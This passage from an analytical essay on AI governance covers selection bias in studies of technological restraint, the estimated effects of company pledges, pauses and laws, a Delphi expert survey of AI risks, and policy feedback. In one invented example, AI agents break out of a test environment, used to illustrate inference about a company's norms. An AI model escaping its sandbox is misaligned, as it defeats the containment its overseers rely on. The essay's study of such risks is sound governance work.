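Neither case refutes Dafoe's mechanism. Germany could give up reactors without becoming vulnerable to France because it could burn coal and gas or build wind farms instead. The theory predicts restraint in such conditions. It predicts much less restraint for a technology that brings a decisive military or economic advantage and has no close substitute, and people disagree about whether AI is such a technology.

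The Fukushima comparison is also hard to repeat for AI because companies offer the same models in many countries. A serious incident abroad would change regulation at home, but it would also be evidence of danger at home, so it would affect both v and u.

### Which cases count

AI Impacts defines a case by both the restraint and the reason for it. Its collection can therefore show that restraint is possible, but not how often it happens or what causes it.

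Suppose researchers collect 20 restrained technologies and find that scientists opposed 15 of them. Two very different histories, both invented, could produce this collection.

| | Opposed by scientists | Not opposed | Effect of opposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| History A | 15 of 100 restrained | 5 of 100 restrained | +10 points |
| History B | 15 of 150 restrained | 5 of 50 restrained | None |

Opposition triples the chance of restraint in History A and makes no difference in History B. To tell the two histories apart, researchers need data on the technologies that went ahead. They could start with a list of inventions that people considered promising at some past date, chosen without regard to what became of them, and then record the opposition and outcome for each one.

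Determinists also face a selection problem, because technologies that people never developed leave few traces. In *No True Scotland*, an essay on which historical societies count as evidence, the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas discusses wooden towers built in the second century in what is now Peshawar. They were far larger than almost anything in Rome, but lightning burned them down. A history based on surviving stone would miss them and make past societies look more alike than they were.

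Maas collects cases of societies that took unexpected technological paths. For example, Cahokia, in North America, became a large and complex society without writing, and Pacific navigators made charts from sticks. Maas argues that a determinist can't exclude such societies by defining a civilisation as one that has certain technologies, because the claim that all civilisations converged on those technologies would then be circular. He considers other criteria, including monumental art, the welfare of the population, survival against rivals and contribution to the Industrial Revolution, and finds none that justifies excluding them. Even the last gives no clear boundary, since historians disagree about whether coal, population, printing or culture was the bottleneck.

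He includes premodern cases and then judges how much each can show. He accepts that recent societies resemble ours more closely and may teach us more. Cahokia had no literate neighbour threatening to conquer it, so its divergence is evidence against a single path for all societies but hardly bears on a theory about competition. The Bronze Age states that fell to the less technologically equipped Sea Peoples are a better test of that theory, because they faced competition and the more advanced side lost. One defeat is still weak evidence about a tendency that operates over many contests.

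### Pledges, pauses and laws at AI companies

The direct evidence on how institutions and norms affect AI consists mostly of individual actions, such as a company making or dropping a promise, stopping a training run or signing an agreement. To find the effect of a rule or norm that seems to explain one of these actions, an analyst has to estimate what would have happened without that rule or norm. The numbers in the following examples are invented.

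Suppose a company withdraws a promise to pause development if its safeguards prove inadequate. Suppose also that there is a 20 per cent chance that the safeguards will prove inadequate, and that if they do, the company would have a 50 per cent chance of pausing with the promise in place and a 10 per cent chance without it. Withdrawing the promise then lowers the probability of a pause by 0.2 × (0.5 − 0.1), or 8 percentage points. The effect would be larger if rivals dropped similar promises in response.

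A company may pause training for reasons other than a norm of caution. If it stops for 14 days after its AI agents break out of a test environment, and its engineers needed 10 days to repair the fault anyway, caution accounts for only four of those days. The need for repairs also makes the pause weaker evidence of the company's norms. Suppose a company with strong norms would pause after 60 per cent of such accidents, and one with weak norms would pause after 40 per cent, simply to make repairs. After a pause, an observer who began at even odds should be 60 per cent confident that the norms are strong. If the pause continues after the repairs, which might happen in 30 per cent of accidents with strong norms and 5 per cent with weak ones, that confidence should be 86 per cent.

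Cancelling a public release reduces misuse by customers, but may do little about accidents inside the company if its own staff keep using the system. The effect on misuse depends on whether another company soon releases something similar. If a rival does so three months later, the cancellation only delays that misuse by three months.

Joint letters and voluntary agreements work partly by changing what companies expect each other to do. As in the earlier model of two racing firms, a change in expectations can change behaviour only where pacing is an equilibrium. To estimate the effect, an analyst can look for companies taking new steps that require some sacrifice. For example, an agreement to appoint outside auditors has no immediate effect on a company that already has them.

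Companies may change their behavior before a law is enforced, which can make its effect hard to measure. Suppose there are 100 incidents a year when a legislature passes a law. The number falls to 80 as companies prepare for the law, and then to 75 once the regulator can impose fines. Comparing the years just before and after enforcement would give an effect of 5 fewer incidents a year instead of 25. The comparison can also overstate the law's effect if incidents were already falling for another reason, such as customers demanding safer products.

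Companies are also more likely to announce a pause than to announce that a training run continued after a warning. Counting announced pauses therefore has the same problem as collecting examples of restrained technologies, because both leave out cases where there was no restraint. The most useful record would cover every occasion on which a company's own rules required it to decide whether to stop or continue, whatever it decided.

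### What expert judgement adds

Where there are few records, researchers can ask experts. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and revise their answers. The survey ran in three rounds from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all three.

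For each of 24 risks, participants distributed 100 points across five levels of harm that might occur within five years. They did this for a "business as usual" scenario, where organisations and governments add no new measures against AI risks, and for one where organisations and governments make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts. The highest level, catastrophic harm, included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage of a similar scale to rights and democracy.

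| Risk | Business as usual | With pragmatic measures | Relative fall, approximate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 43% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% | 39% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

The difference between the scenarios is the panel's estimate of a causal strength in Northcott's sense. On average, its members thought that moderate efforts by governments and companies would reduce the chance of catastrophe from each of these four sources by roughly two fifths to three fifths. They expected mitigation to lower all 24 risks, but none to below 5 per cent.

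Saeri and colleagues warn that larger falls in percentage points may partly reflect higher starting values, which leave more room to fall. That can't explain the figure for competitive dynamics, which started lowest of the four and fell furthest in relative terms. The panel may have believed that rules work especially well against competitive races. But panel members rated only the risks in their own areas of expertise, and between 34 and 163 people rated each risk, so differences between the groups could also explain the larger relative fall.

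A modeller should be careful about putting these numbers into a risk model. The survey described the pragmatic measures in a single sentence, so one participant may have imagined a treaty and another company audits. The average doesn't estimate the effect of any specific policy. Participants also knew they were comparing a world with mitigation to one without it, and most people would feel some pressure to give the world with mitigation a lower number.

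The 24 risks also overlap, so adding their percentages would count some catastrophes twice. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a combined probability.

The absolute probabilities are less reliable than the relative reductions. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues, and Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Estimates from earlier forecasting tournaments ranged from 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030, but they used a much stricter definition of catastrophe (800 million deaths in one case).

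The panel also rated how responsible different actors are for addressing each risk, and gave developers of general-purpose AI and governance bodies 4 or 5 out of 5 for nearly all of the risks. These scores are not causal weights, because the definition of responsibility combined who ought to act, who is able to act, and whose conduct contributes to the harm. A government with a clear duty to act but few inspectors could score highly while having little effect.

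MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study for general readers, lists enforceable rules among the implications. It argues that voluntary action will fall short because the public bears most of the harm, while the losses from slowing down fall on the developers who do so. This is a reasonable inference from theory, but the survey included no question about whether any particular rule would work. The full paper adds that competition may both weaken developers' precautions and lead them to press for weaker regulation. A risk model should represent this effect, since it could cause the two groups that the panel considered most responsible to fail together.

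Researchers can use conditional questions to ask about specific policies. The Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the earlier comparison of worried and sceptical forecasters, has used such questions to find out which events would change people's estimates. A forecaster might give one probability of catastrophe if a certain law passes and another if it doesn't, but the difference between the two need not be the effect of the law.

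Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that AI turns out to be visibly dangerous. A legislature would pass a law 80 per cent of the time if it does, and 20 per cent of the time if it doesn't. The law halves the risk of catastrophe in both cases, from 20 to 10 per cent if AI is visibly dangerous and from 2 to 1 per cent if it isn't. A consistent forecaster who makes these assumptions will put the chance of catastrophe at 6.7 per cent if the law passes and 3.7 per cent if it doesn't. The law seems to add 3 percentage points of risk because it is more likely to pass when AI is visibly dangerous.

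The forecaster's estimate has the same problem as the regression. A better question would ask about a law that passes for a reason unrelated to the danger, such as a budget bargain, or would specify the level of danger before asking about the law. In this example, both versions would show the risk falling by half. Forecasters may still disagree, but their disagreement will be about the size of the law's effect.

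### When the rules change

An accurate estimate can become inaccurate when policy changes, as the economist Robert Lucas argued about economic models in 1976. People base their behaviour partly on the rules they expect, so a relationship measured under one set of rules may not hold under another.

The illustrative equations show a mild version of this. When governments respond to incidents, an outside push of one unit lowers incidents by 0.36. Suppose a new law fixes regulation for ten years, so that it no longer responds to incidents. The same push now lowers incidents by the full 0.5, because governments no longer relax the rules as incidents fall. But a new danger that would add one incident without any response now adds the full one, rather than 0.71. Both weights have changed, although a unit of regulation prevents as many incidents as before.

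A rule's effect can change as companies adapt to it. Suppose a rule requires testing for training runs above a certain size. In its first year, ten runs are above the limit and testing prevents two incidents. Once companies expect the rule to last, they redesign six of the runs to fall below the limit. If the risk was spread evenly across the ten runs, testing now prevents 0.8 incidents instead of two. A modeller who used the first year's figure for a permanent rule would overstate its effect by a factor of 2.5.

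Companies might also become more careful because they expect stricter rules if they cause an accident. A study of companies in this position could find that voluntary norms work well, even though part of the effect comes from the threat of regulation. That part should be attributed to institutions, because the threat would disappear if the government promised never to regulate.

The Delphi figures raise the same difficulty. Under business as usual, governments add no new measures for five years, whatever happens. If a government would respond to a run of serious incidents, the scenario describes a policy nobody intends to follow, and its 21.5 per cent figure for dangerous capabilities is not a forecast. A modeller can still use the figure as the no-response end of a range, alongside the kind of policy rule described in the previous section.
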